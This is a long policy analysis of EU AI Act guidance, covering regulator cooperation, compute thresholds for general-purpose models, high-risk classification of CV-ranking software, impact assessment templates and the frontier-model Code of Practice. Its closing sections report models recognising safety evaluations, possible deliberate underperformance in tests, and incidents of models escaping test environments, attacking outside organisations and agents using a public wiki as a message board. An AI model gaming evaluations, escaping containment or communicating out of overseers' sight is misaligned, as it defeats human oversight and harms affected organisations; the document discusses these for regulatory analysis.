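The guidelines are due to cover transparency, among other subjects, and to include practical examples. For the maker of the CV software, the most useful example would be a bias test that both a market surveillance authority and a data protection authority accept. But the market surveillance authorities, which will inspect most high-risk systems, are not co-authors of the guidelines and can influence them mainly through their governments' seats on the AI Board.

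The EDPB has no seat on the AI Board. Its *Cross-regulatory cooperation* page lists several bodies of which it is a member, including the High-Level Group for the DMA, but not the AI Board. In their joint opinion on the AI Act amendment, the EDPB and the EDPS asked for the EDPB to become an observer on the Board, as the EDPS already is. They also warned that simplification must not lower the protection of fundamental rights, according to Inside Privacy's *European Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). As an observer, the EDPB would see drafts early enough to point out a conflict with data protection law.

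### When the committee can only advise

Early involvement matters because the Commission can publish a text that a committee of regulators dislikes. It has long been able to do this with adequacy decisions, in which it declares that a country outside the EU protects personal data well enough for companies to send data there freely. The EDPB gives an opinion on each draft, but the Commission does not have to follow it.

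Lynskey, Murphy and Nolan (2025), in *Digital Empire or Digital Fiefdoms?*, read 15 adequacy decisions, 11 from before the GDPR and four from after it, and the regulators' opinions on them. Before the GDPR, the Article 29 Working Party often dealt with the foreign country directly. For example, it put questions to New Zealand's privacy commissioner and sent Israel a list of points to reform. The EDPB now receives the information the Commission has gathered, usually late in the process.

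In the American case, President Biden and the Commission's president announced an agreement in principle in March 2022. The Commission produced a draft decision in December, the EDPB gave its opinion in February 2023, and the Commission adopted the decision in July. By the time the regulators commented, the Commission had committed itself politically. It also adopted its decision on Japan even though the EDPB had said that "a number of concerns" remained.

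The EDPB had even less influence when the Commission reviewed the 11 older decisions in January 2024. The Commission concluded that all 11 countries still ensured adequate protection and did not formally ask for the EDPB's opinion. The GDPR calls for an opinion on whether a country "no longer ensures" adequate protection, and the Commission apparently took this to exclude countries it meant to approve again. In 2001 the Working Party had wanted Canada to require safeguards when data received from Europe was passed on to other countries. According to Lynskey and colleagues, Canada still requires little more than transparency for such transfers.

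Their evidence is strongest on procedure, where it rests on dates. There is more disagreement about whether the Commission's standards are too low. The EDPB had criticised American intelligence agencies' power to collect data in bulk without prior independent approval. In September 2025 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision on the United States anyway, holding that later review by a court-like body could be enough. Philippe Latombe, the French politician who had brought the case, appealed.

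The Commission and the EDPB also disagree about what a "transfer" is. Suppose the maker of the CV software sends job applications to an American AI developer that already falls under the GDPR because it sells its services in Europe. The EDPB treats this as a transfer that needs a legal safeguard, but the Commission does not consider it a transfer. A company that follows the EDPB therefore needs a safeguard, but the Commission's main template, its standard contractual clauses, is not meant for such recipients. The General Court has since repeated the EDPB's definition in *Bindl v Commission* (2025).

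The AI Board could end up in a similar position with the Commission's AI Act guidelines. One advantage it has over the EDPB is that its members represent governments, which can put political pressure on the Commission. That may make the Commission listen more, though not necessarily for the sake of consistency.

### Joint advice in the United Kingdom

The EDPS's *Towards a Digital Clearinghouse 2.0* (2025) proposes a permanent forum where EU digital regulators would share expertise and, where the law allows, information about ongoing cases. Citing national experience, the EDPS wanted the forum to have a well-resourced secretariat. Information sharing also raises a legal problem, and AZOP reported that in July 2026 the EDPB called for a clear legal basis for it.

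The United Kingdom's competition, data protection and communications regulators set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in July 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in April 2021. The forum is voluntary and has no power to decide cases, so each regulator still enforces its own laws.

In April 2024 the four regulators began a one-year pilot called the AI and Digital Hub. A company with a new AI or digital product could submit a question that concerned at least two of them and get one free, joint answer. The advice was informal and did not bind the regulators. They published anonymised case studies of their answers for other companies to use.

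This helps a company in a way that separate guidelines cannot, because the regulators have to reconcile their views on a particular product before they reply. The published case studies show that they could do so, but don't show whether their enforcement teams later acted on the answers or whether companies changed their products.

The British model is also easier to run than a European one, since each of its members is the only regulator of its kind in the country. An EU equivalent would have to bring together different kinds of regulators and keep the 27 national regulators of each kind consistent with one another. Even the British forum does not include the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces British equality law, although a maker of recruitment software would probably have had its hardest questions about discrimination.

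## What have the AI Act guidelines made clearer?

The European Commission has issued guidelines, some final and some in draft, on which models and systems the AI Act covers and on several of its duties. They clarify a number of terms and supply a few missing figures. They give much less help with test methods and almost none with choices between conflicting values.

### Which models are general-purpose?

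The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently. A developer can't tell from those words whether a particular model qualifies. The preamble adds that a model should count if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data, but it doesn't define "a large amount."

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single calculations) and it can produce certain kinds of output. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) lists these as language (text or audio), images made from text, and video made from text.

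Developers can estimate the operations used to train a language model by multiplying six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a small modern model. The threshold therefore lets engineers calculate what the preamble only hinted at.

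The amount of compute used in training is only an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reports two examples from the guidelines. A language model trained on a broad range of text with 10²⁴ operations is general-purpose, but a speech transcription model trained with as many operations is not, because it does one narrow task. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson called the criterion fairly straightforward. That is true for most models, but if a language model was trained mainly on chemistry papers and can also chat passably about other subjects, its developer would still have to argue about what "generality" means.

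The consultation made a difference to this figure. The Commission had first proposed 10²², which would have covered many more small models.

### When does adapting a model make a company its provider?

Most companies that work with general-purpose models adapt existing ones. The Act's articles don't specify how much a company can change a model before taking on a provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company takes on those duties if its change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission generally presumes such an effect if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

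Suppose the maker of the CV software starts from a free model with 8 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The company trains the model further on its 200,000 old applications, each about 1,000 tokens long, going through them three times.

- Original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- One-third threshold: 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- The company's training: 6 × 8 billion × 600 million ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations

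The company is at about one eight-thousandth of the threshold and would have to go through the applications 25,000 times to reach it. If it can't find out how the original developer trained the model, it can use a third of 10²³ as the threshold instead, or a third of 10²⁵ if the model carries systemic risk. It would still be far below either figure.

A start-up that trained the same model on another 6 trillion tokens of legal texts would use 2.9 × 10²³ operations, or 40% of the original amount, and would become a provider. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that the start-up's documentation, training data summary and copyright policy would need to cover only its own additions. A company that modifies a systemic-risk model enough to cross the threshold takes on all the duties for such models.

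The rule spares small modifiers, as the Commission intended. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that they should not be "unduly burdened". According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the final version also clarified that the threshold applies only when another company modifies the model. If the original developer modifies it, it remains the same model.

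However, computation is a crude measure of change. If the start-up spent the same 2.9 × 10²³ operations modifying a model that had taken ten times as much computation to train as the previous one, its share would be 4% and it would not become a provider. Yet it would have used almost three times the amount that makes a new model general-purpose. Developers can also change a model's behaviour considerably with very little training, for example by removing its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

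Uuk reported in November 2026 on an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others. The signatories said that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as how much computation a provider used. The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties only in August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on the 24th of that month, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

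The maker of the CV software should also read the model's licence. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, when another company builds a model into a product for the EU market, the original developer keeps the model duties unless it has explicitly excluded that market. If it has, the maker of the CV software could become responsible for the model without having trained it.

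### When is a system high-risk?

Most companies more urgently need to know whether their product is a high-risk system. The European Commission answered this question at length in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and a system falls under the annex if its provider intends it for one of those uses.

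Under the Act, a system's "intended purpose" is determined by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The European Commission's guidelines add that if a company advertises an office assistant for every kind of task and doesn't consistently rule out hiring, the Commission will treat hiring as one of the assistant's intended purposes, particularly where that use is feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding hiring in the terms of service won't help if the marketing encourages recruiters to use the product.

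Providers could object to the Commission's reading because the Act separates a system's intended purpose from its foreseeable misuse, while the Commission uses foreseeability to fill in a purpose that the provider never stated. But without such a rule, a provider could avoid the high-risk duties by describing its system's purpose vaguely. Whichever reading the CJEU prefers, a company can follow the Commission's advice now by excluding the same uses in all its documents.

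The other way for an AI system to be high-risk is through a regulated product, such as a lift or a toy. The system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must need a conformity assessment by an independent body. The European Commission's draft guidelines used two tests for a safety component, protective purpose and dangerous failure, and illustrated them with examples. Legislators wrote much the same tests into the Act in July 2026.

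Two pieces of energy-saving software can therefore be classified differently. Software that adjusts the combustion in a household gas appliance is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or a carbon monoxide leak. Software that learns when a family is at home and schedules the heating accordingly is not, because its failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills. Software that times lift doors is also a safety component, even if its provider was thinking only of efficiency, because a door that closes on someone can injure them.

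Manufacturers of some toys and machines may skip the independent assessment if they follow harmonised standards. The Commission also says that using this option doesn't make the AI system any less high-risk.

The Commission wrote that it could not list every high-risk product. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), legislators have since required it to adopt delegated acts (binding rules that supplement a law) on the product-related systems covered by Article 6(1) and on which of the Act's requirements may be limited for them.

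### The exemptions

A system on the Annex III list can still escape high-risk status under Article 6(3) if it meets one of four conditions. The European Commission wants authorities to read these narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Its examples from recruitment show where it draws the line:

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Example of an exempt tool | What would rule out the exemption |
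|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register | Scoring or ranking applicants |
| (b) Improves finished human work | Flags contradictions in completed work (a general example, not from recruitment) | Proposing a substantially different result |
| (c) Detects patterns in past decisions | Audits anonymised hiring decisions for bias | Evaluating the recruiters personally |
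| (d) Preparatory task | Organises CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Recommending or evaluating a particular person |

No exemption applies if the system profiles people. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work. In the Commission's view, sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it can be done without predicting or judging anything about them.

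Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption from the high-risk rules. Before they sell the system, they must write down their reasons and register it in an EU database. Authorities can ask for those reasons, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid them.

### Software that ranks applicants

The maker of the CV software can now work out whether its main product, which scores each applicant and shows recruiters a ranked list, is high-risk. The software learned its scoring from old applications, so it is clearly an AI system. The company sells it for selecting applicants, a use listed in Annex III.

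According to the Commission, the company's system isn't exempt just because a recruiter makes every decision and can ignore the ranking, since human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. The Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, so that oversight can't also be a reason to exempt them. The Commission's closest example is a matching tool that shows recruiters the "top 5 candidates". Recruiters may override the tool, but it is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input for their decision.

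None of the exemptions fits. Ranking is more than a narrow procedural task, and scoring an applicant is an evaluation, not preparation for one. The software also doesn't improve or check a decision that a person has already made. Even if one of the conditions did fit, the software wouldn't be exempt, because it predicts how suitable people are for a job, which is profiling.

The company also can't split the product into a harmless program that reads CVs and another that scores them, because the Commission would assess the two together. Freshfields notes that the only exception is for genuinely separable components that don't contribute to the high-risk purpose. The software is therefore high-risk, and the company has to comply with Article 9 and the other main duties from December 2027.

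Before the draft, the company would probably have reached the same conclusion from the Act, which names filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. For this product, the draft mainly helps by ruling out the company's excuses.

### A CV search sorted by relevance

Suppose the company also sells a search engine for CVs. A recruiter types in "warehouse manager, German, forklift licence" and the software lists everyone in the employer's database, with the closest matches at the top and no scores shown.

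In its examples, the Commission exempts a tool that organises CVs in a searchable database, but treats as high-risk a sourcing tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, searches several databases and returns a shortlist. It calls organising the CVs a narrow procedural task, although it cites the condition for preparatory tasks. The company's search engine resembles the exempt database. But if 3,000 CVs match to some degree, few recruiters will read past the first fifty, so the order of the results has much the same effect as a shortlist.

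The Commission's more general remarks don't resolve the conflict either. The Act's preamble names searching and indexing as preparatory tasks, which favours an exemption. But the Commission says that a tool evaluates candidates if it appreciably influences the process, for example by prioritising certain applications. In an example about visa files, it allows software to sort documents if it doesn't rank them "in a manner that evaluates", which implies that some rankings don't evaluate.

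Whether CV search software is high-risk probably depends on how it calculates relevance. If it sorts by date or counts the recruiter's own keywords, it doesn't assess candidates and should be exempt. If it ranks people higher because they resemble past employees who did well, it predicts suitability and is high-risk. Many modern search tools fall between these cases. They use a language model to recognise that "shift supervisor" is close to "warehouse manager", so they interpret a CV but don't predict how its author would perform. The Commission gives no example of this.

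The company can ask the Commission's AI Act Service Desk or its national authority. To be safe, it could also treat the search engine as high-risk. A less cautious competitor might claim the exemption, register it and charge less until an authority objects.

The final guidelines might settle the question. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, but does not appear to have adopted a final version by late November. Companies are already using the draft. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* advises most businesses to treat it as a roadmap, and Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects it to become a benchmark for market surveillance authorities. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification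 of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that industry got the detailed guidance it had asked for in the same week that the deadlines moved.

Even a perfect final version would only clarify that Article 9 applies to the maker of the ranking software. It would not help the company decide whether a two-point gap between older and younger applicants is acceptable. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on the requirements themselves.

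### What is an AI system, and which practices are banned?

The Commission's first two sets of guidelines, from February 2025, cover the definition of an AI system and the banned practices. Each set includes at least one example that is hard to reconcile with the law.

Under the Act, an AI system infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The guidelines exclude systems that use established methods such as linear or logistic regression for optimisation. Logistic regression learns from past cases how much each factor should count towards a yes-or-no outcome, and lenders have used it for decades to predict who will repay a loan. The Commission acknowledged that such methods can infer, but said that they don't go beyond basic data processing. A lender with a simple statistical score could therefore argue that the duties for credit scoring don't apply to it,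 although its rejected customers are no better off than those rejected by a neural network.

Article 5 prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The article doesn't mention biometric data, meaning data about people's bodies or behaviour, such as facial expressions or typing rhythm. In its guidelines, the Commission nevertheless limited the ban to systems that use such data, relying on the Act's preamble and on its definition of emotion recognition.

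The European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems repeat that software uses biometric data when it infers emotions from the way someone types, but not when it infers them from typed text to determine an article's tone. On this reading, an employer may not use AI to detect stress in an employee's keystrokes but may use it to detect stress in the wording of the employee's emails. This makes the ban on inferring emotions at work easier to apply, but it may leave out people whom legislators meant to protect.

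Both examples clarify a term by narrowing it. That gives companies a firm answer for now, but one that the CJEU could still overturn.

### Labelling and incident reports

The Commission has used guidelines and codes for different parts of the transparency rules. Article 50 of the Act requires providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious, and to mark AI-generated content. According to NSF's *Draft guidance on the implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026), the guidelines clarify the scope of these duties and cover points that the code of practice on marking and labelling leaves out. A company offering an automated interviewer would therefore consult the guidelines on whether it must identify the interviewer as AI, and the code on how to mark the voice recordings it generates.

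The Commission issued draft guidance and a reporting template for serious incidents involving high-risk systems, according to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank. The template lets authorities compare reports, but it does not resolve disagreements about what counts as serious.

### The impact assessment template

The Commission's form for the fundamental rights assessment will leave companies less choice than its other documents. Article 27 of the Act requires this assessment from certain deployers (organisations that use AI systems), namely public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that hires staff with the CV software will have to carry out an assessment from December 2027, but a supermarket chain using the same software normally won't.

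The Act lists what the assessment must contain. The council would have to describe how it uses the software, for how long and how often, who is affected, which harms are likely, how people oversee the system, and what the council will do if something goes wrong. The AI Office published a draft template in November 2026, with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The template turns the list into questions, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

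Once the template is final, Article 27(3), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, requires deployers to submit a completed copy when they notify the market surveillance authority of their results. The obligation comes from the Act, but the AI Office decides what the form contains. A company that disagrees with a guideline can ignore it and defend its own reading, but a deployer can't replace the form with its own.

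The authority receives every assessment, so it can compare the council's answers with those of other employers that use the same software. Data protection impact assessments usually stay with the organisation that wrote them, and data protection professionals told noyb that risk assessments tend to reach a predetermined result. Sending the authority a copy doesn't prevent this, but it makes a careless assessment easier to find if someone there reads it.

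A form can contain good questions without providing a method for answering them. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers, deployers and experts in five countries for a December 2025 report. It found that many people who work with high-risk systems don't know how to systematically assess or reduce the risks to rights, according to *FRA report calls for effective fundamental rights assessment of high-risk AI* (2025), a summary by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA).

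The Commission's research department has published a method for assessing AI's impact on fundamental rights. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) is written for researchers who apply for EU funding, however, and its legal notice states that it is not official EU guidance. The assessor rates likelihood and severity separately for each right on a four-level scale, without numerical scores or averaging across rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*).

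Mantelero's method bans averaging across risks. Suppose the council finds a serious risk of age discrimination, a minor risk to privacy and hardly any risk to freedom of expression. The average would be moderate and hide the serious risk. Under the method, the council has to deal with that risk separately, however good the other ratings are. Two assessors could still disagree about whether a two-point gap is serious, and the method doesn't establish which level of risk the council may accept.

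In an April 2025 statement, the European network of national human rights institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) urged the Commission to consult the public on the template and to write guidance on how to conduct the assessments. The Commission has opened a consultation, which runs until 15 January 2027, but has provided only part of the guidance. The explanatory notice that accompanies the draft covers matters such as which deployers need an assessment, when they must do it, and how their duties relate to those of the provider.

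If the council must also do a data protection impact assessment, the fundamental rights assessment complements it under Article 27(4), so the council shouldn't have to repeat its answers.

The AI Office has asked deployers to test the draft on their own systems before it finalizes the text. Testing could reveal problems that lawyers' comments would miss, such as a question the council can't answer because the maker of the CV software never told it about the gap between older and younger applicants.

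## Can guidance show whether a frontier AI model is safe enough?

The maker of the CV software has to decide whether a two-point gap between older and younger applicants is acceptable. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, face the same kind of question about much larger harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's network. Their position is simpler in that they answer to a single supervisor for these duties, the AI Office, and have one detailed document to follow, the Code of Practice.

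### The duties for models with systemic risk

*Article 55* of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale, either because so many people use them or because they could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Legislators presume such a risk above a certain amount of training computation, a threshold that the European Commission is reviewing. Providers of these models must:

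- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection

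None of these duties establishes when a provider has reduced a risk far enough. Article 9, which applies to the CV software, at least requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but Article 55 doesn't contain the word "acceptable".

### From four duties to ten commitments

The Code of Practice fills in much of this. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 interested parties. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) contains ten commitments and applies only to models with systemic risk.

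A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will find, measure and reduce systemic risks. It must consider at least four: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and large-scale harmful manipulation. For each risk, it defines tiers, or measurable levels of dangerous ability, and describes the safeguards it would need at each level. At least one tier must be beyond what the model can currently do, so that the company plans for the next level before the model reaches it.

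A developer might, for example, put a model in its first cyber tier if the model can find known flaws in software, in the second if it can take over a small, poorly defended network, and in the third if it can break into a well-defended company without human help. The developer might promise to block hacking requests at the second tier and to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against state-backed thieves at the third. Before release, the developer compares the model's test results with the tiers, leaves a safety margin and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer has committed not to release the model until it is.

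Signatories can test a model with sets of questions, simulated tasks, attacks by specialists, or studies of how much the model helps people do something harmful. In many cases they have committed to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. They normally bring in independent outside evaluators, but may skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. They report the results to the AI Office before release.

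The Code is most precise about incidents, where it replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines that run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
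| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Updates follow at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Outside groups have also interpreted the Code. METR (2025), an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, wrote an example framework that a developer might adopt. It is based mainly on the Code, and anyone may reuse it. A later version marks which passages come from the Code or the Act and adds METR's own readings of what the Code requires. Some sections remain placeholders for each developer to fill in.

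### Relying on the Code, a standard or a guideline

A provider can show that it complies with Article 55 in three ways. It may rely on an approved code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Following such a standard would create a presumption of compliance, which the Commission would have to disprove. Under *Article 55, EU AI Act*, a provider that does neither must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. No harmonised standard appears to cover these duties yet, so for now a provider can either rely on the Code or use its own method.

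Relying on the Code gives a provider less protection than a presumption of conformity would. The Commission said in its 2025 guidelines that it would focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, so they don't have to argue that the commitments are good enough. It also has to take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. But signing the Code without acting on it doesn't show compliance, and the Commission could still find that a signatory broke the Act. Breaking the Code isn't an offence in itself, because the Commission can fine a provider only for breaching the Act or obstructing its supervision. A signatory that missed one commitment could still try to show that it met the legal duty in another way.

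The Commission's guidelines help a provider work out whether Article 55 applies to its model, but the provider can't present compliance with them as proof that the model is safe. At most, it could argue that the Commission should follow its own published interpretation.

### Who signed

More than twenty companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. When it signed, Google warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

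Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, because it considered the copyright rules an overreach. So the safety chapter was less controversial among the large American developers than the rest of the Code.

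Kaplan was right that the Code is more demanding than the text of the Act. Article 55 does not mention risk tiers, outside evaluators or the structure of a company's management. Meta was free to refuse to sign for that reason, but it remains subject to the Act. In its guidelines, the Commission suggested that providers that don't sign the Code compare their own measures with it, and warned them to expect more requests for information. A company that refuses to sign may therefore still have to explain how its measures compare with the Code's.

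### The report on Commitment 8

In Commitment 8, signatories promise to define clear responsibilities for managing systemic risk, give adequate resources to the people responsible, and promote a healthy risk culture. "Clear responsibilities" could mean anything from a name on an organisation chart to a separate department. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) shows how much meaning careful interpretation can find in such a phrase.

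The Code names four responsibilities:

- Oversight means supervising how the company handles risk, typically through a committee of the board.
- Ownership means managing the risks day to day, which falls to the executives who run research and products.
- Support and monitoring means helping those executives and checking on them, for instance through a chief risk officer.
- Assurance means giving the board an independent view of whether the whole arrangement works, as auditors do.

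The report interprets these terms using standard legal methods, looking at their ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and related law, and their purpose. It also considers proportionality and the principle of *effet utile*, under which lawyers prefer a reading that gives a rule practical effect. It then compares the results with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for allocating responsibilities.

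Suppose a developer makes its head of research both the owner of cyber risk and the person who monitors it. The Code lists the two responsibilities separately, which suggests they are different jobs. Under a later passage, a signatory counts as having met the measure if, among other things, whoever monitors has no responsibility for research or products. Separating the jobs also fits the purpose of monitoring, which is to catch what someone with a launch date might overlook. The developer should therefore appoint a second person. Proportionality might still let a smaller provider hire an outside auditor instead of building an audit department.

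Interpretation works well here because the question is about organisation. Banks have long separated the people who take risks from those who check them, so guidance can borrow from their practice. Officials can also verify the answers easily by asking who chairs the committee, how often it met and what budget it had. But the report is not binding, and it appeared 15 months after the Code and almost three months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. A company can also satisfy every item and still ignore its risk officer.

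### How much risk is acceptable?

Documented responsibilities don't show whether a model is safe enough. The Code requires each signatory to describe and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. Two developers could therefore both follow the procedure, test equally capable models, and reach opposite decisions, because one set its highest risk tier at the point where a model helps amateurs and the other at the point where it outperforms experts.

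Guidance can set a number for acceptable risk in some fields. American aviation rules require that a failure which would destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable". In 1988 the regulator explained in an advisory circular, a form of non-binding guidance, that this meant a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight. The number was useful because engineers could check a design against it. They know how often pumps, valves and computers fail, and can combine those rates to estimate the risk of losing the aircraft.

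The AI Office could also publish a numerical limit, such as a one in 100,000 chance per year that a model contributes to a catastrophe. Nobody could calculate whether a model met it, because there are no recorded failure rates for such catastrophes, the harm depends on what millions of users do, and developers can't break a model down into parts with known reliability. Experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand, and the company would prefer the lower ones.

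Even with reliable estimates, somebody would have to choose the limit. A limit of one in 100,000 means accepting some chance of mass deaths in return for benefits that mostly go to other people. An elected legislature has a better claim to set that limit than a committee of officials, and a much better claim than a company that profits from the release. European legislators did not set one in Article 55, and the drafters of the Code left that choice to the companies.

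### When a model recognises the test

The other difficulty is finding a test that predicts how a model will behave in real use. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 simulated office tasks in which it could steal a password, and it never does. If the model behaves the same way with customers as in tests, the developer can be 95% confident that it would steal a password in fewer than about 0.3% of such tasks. But if the model can tell a simulation from real work and behaves differently, the results give no upper limit on how often it would steal one in a real office.

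The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of one Anthropic model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such a model may still behave well with customers, but good behaviour in the test is weak evidence that it will.

Capability tests have a similar weakness, because a model that deliberately underperforms could be placed in too low a tier. Signatories to the Code commit to minimising the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. Doing so is a research problem that lawyers can't solve by interpreting "state of the art" more closely. If the best available test is unreliable, a provider can meet the state of the art and still not know whether its model is safe.

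Guidance could still improve how providers use imperfect tests. The AI Office could ask providers to report how often a model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, and to give less weight to results from those tests. It could also ask for other evidence, such as records of how the model behaves after release. Providers' safety claims would then reflect the evidence more accurately, but they could still be wrong.

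### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order providers to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model. Before ordering a measure, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

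It had an early chance to use these powers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

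In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. One set concerned safety and security, the other copyright and transparency. According to Cornelißen, the requests went mainly to companies that were not already talking to the AI Office informally. Early in September OpenAI confirmed that its agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission acknowledged receiving an incident report but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said on 11 September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

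OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests in October. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as Uuk noted, so its questions already cover the weakness of existing tests.

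According to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or slip to January. Officially, it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Any fine for these incidents may depend on whether the Act applies to them. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for those purposes. Lawyers therefore doubted in October that the Commission could act on breaches during testing.

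The Commission's best reply may be that Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. Legislators would hardly have included that word if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's definition of such testing describes a planned trial, so an escape doesn't fit it well.

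The Code supports the Commission's position but doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, and signatories accept that evaluations should take place throughout a model's lifecycle, so neither company can easily argue that its internal tests were unrelated to its commitments. But a voluntary promise can't extend the scope of a law. If the companies contest a fine, the EU courts will decide what "development" covers, whatever the Code or the guidelines say.

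### Providers' own declarations

The Commission mostly has to work with what companies tell it. A provider writes its own framework, chooses its tiers, runs or commissions the tests, and summarises them in its own report. The organisations behind the November open letter want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims. They also urged it to follow up its requests with every available step, from its own evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Their case for verification is persuasive, since the AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic first volunteered were insufficient.

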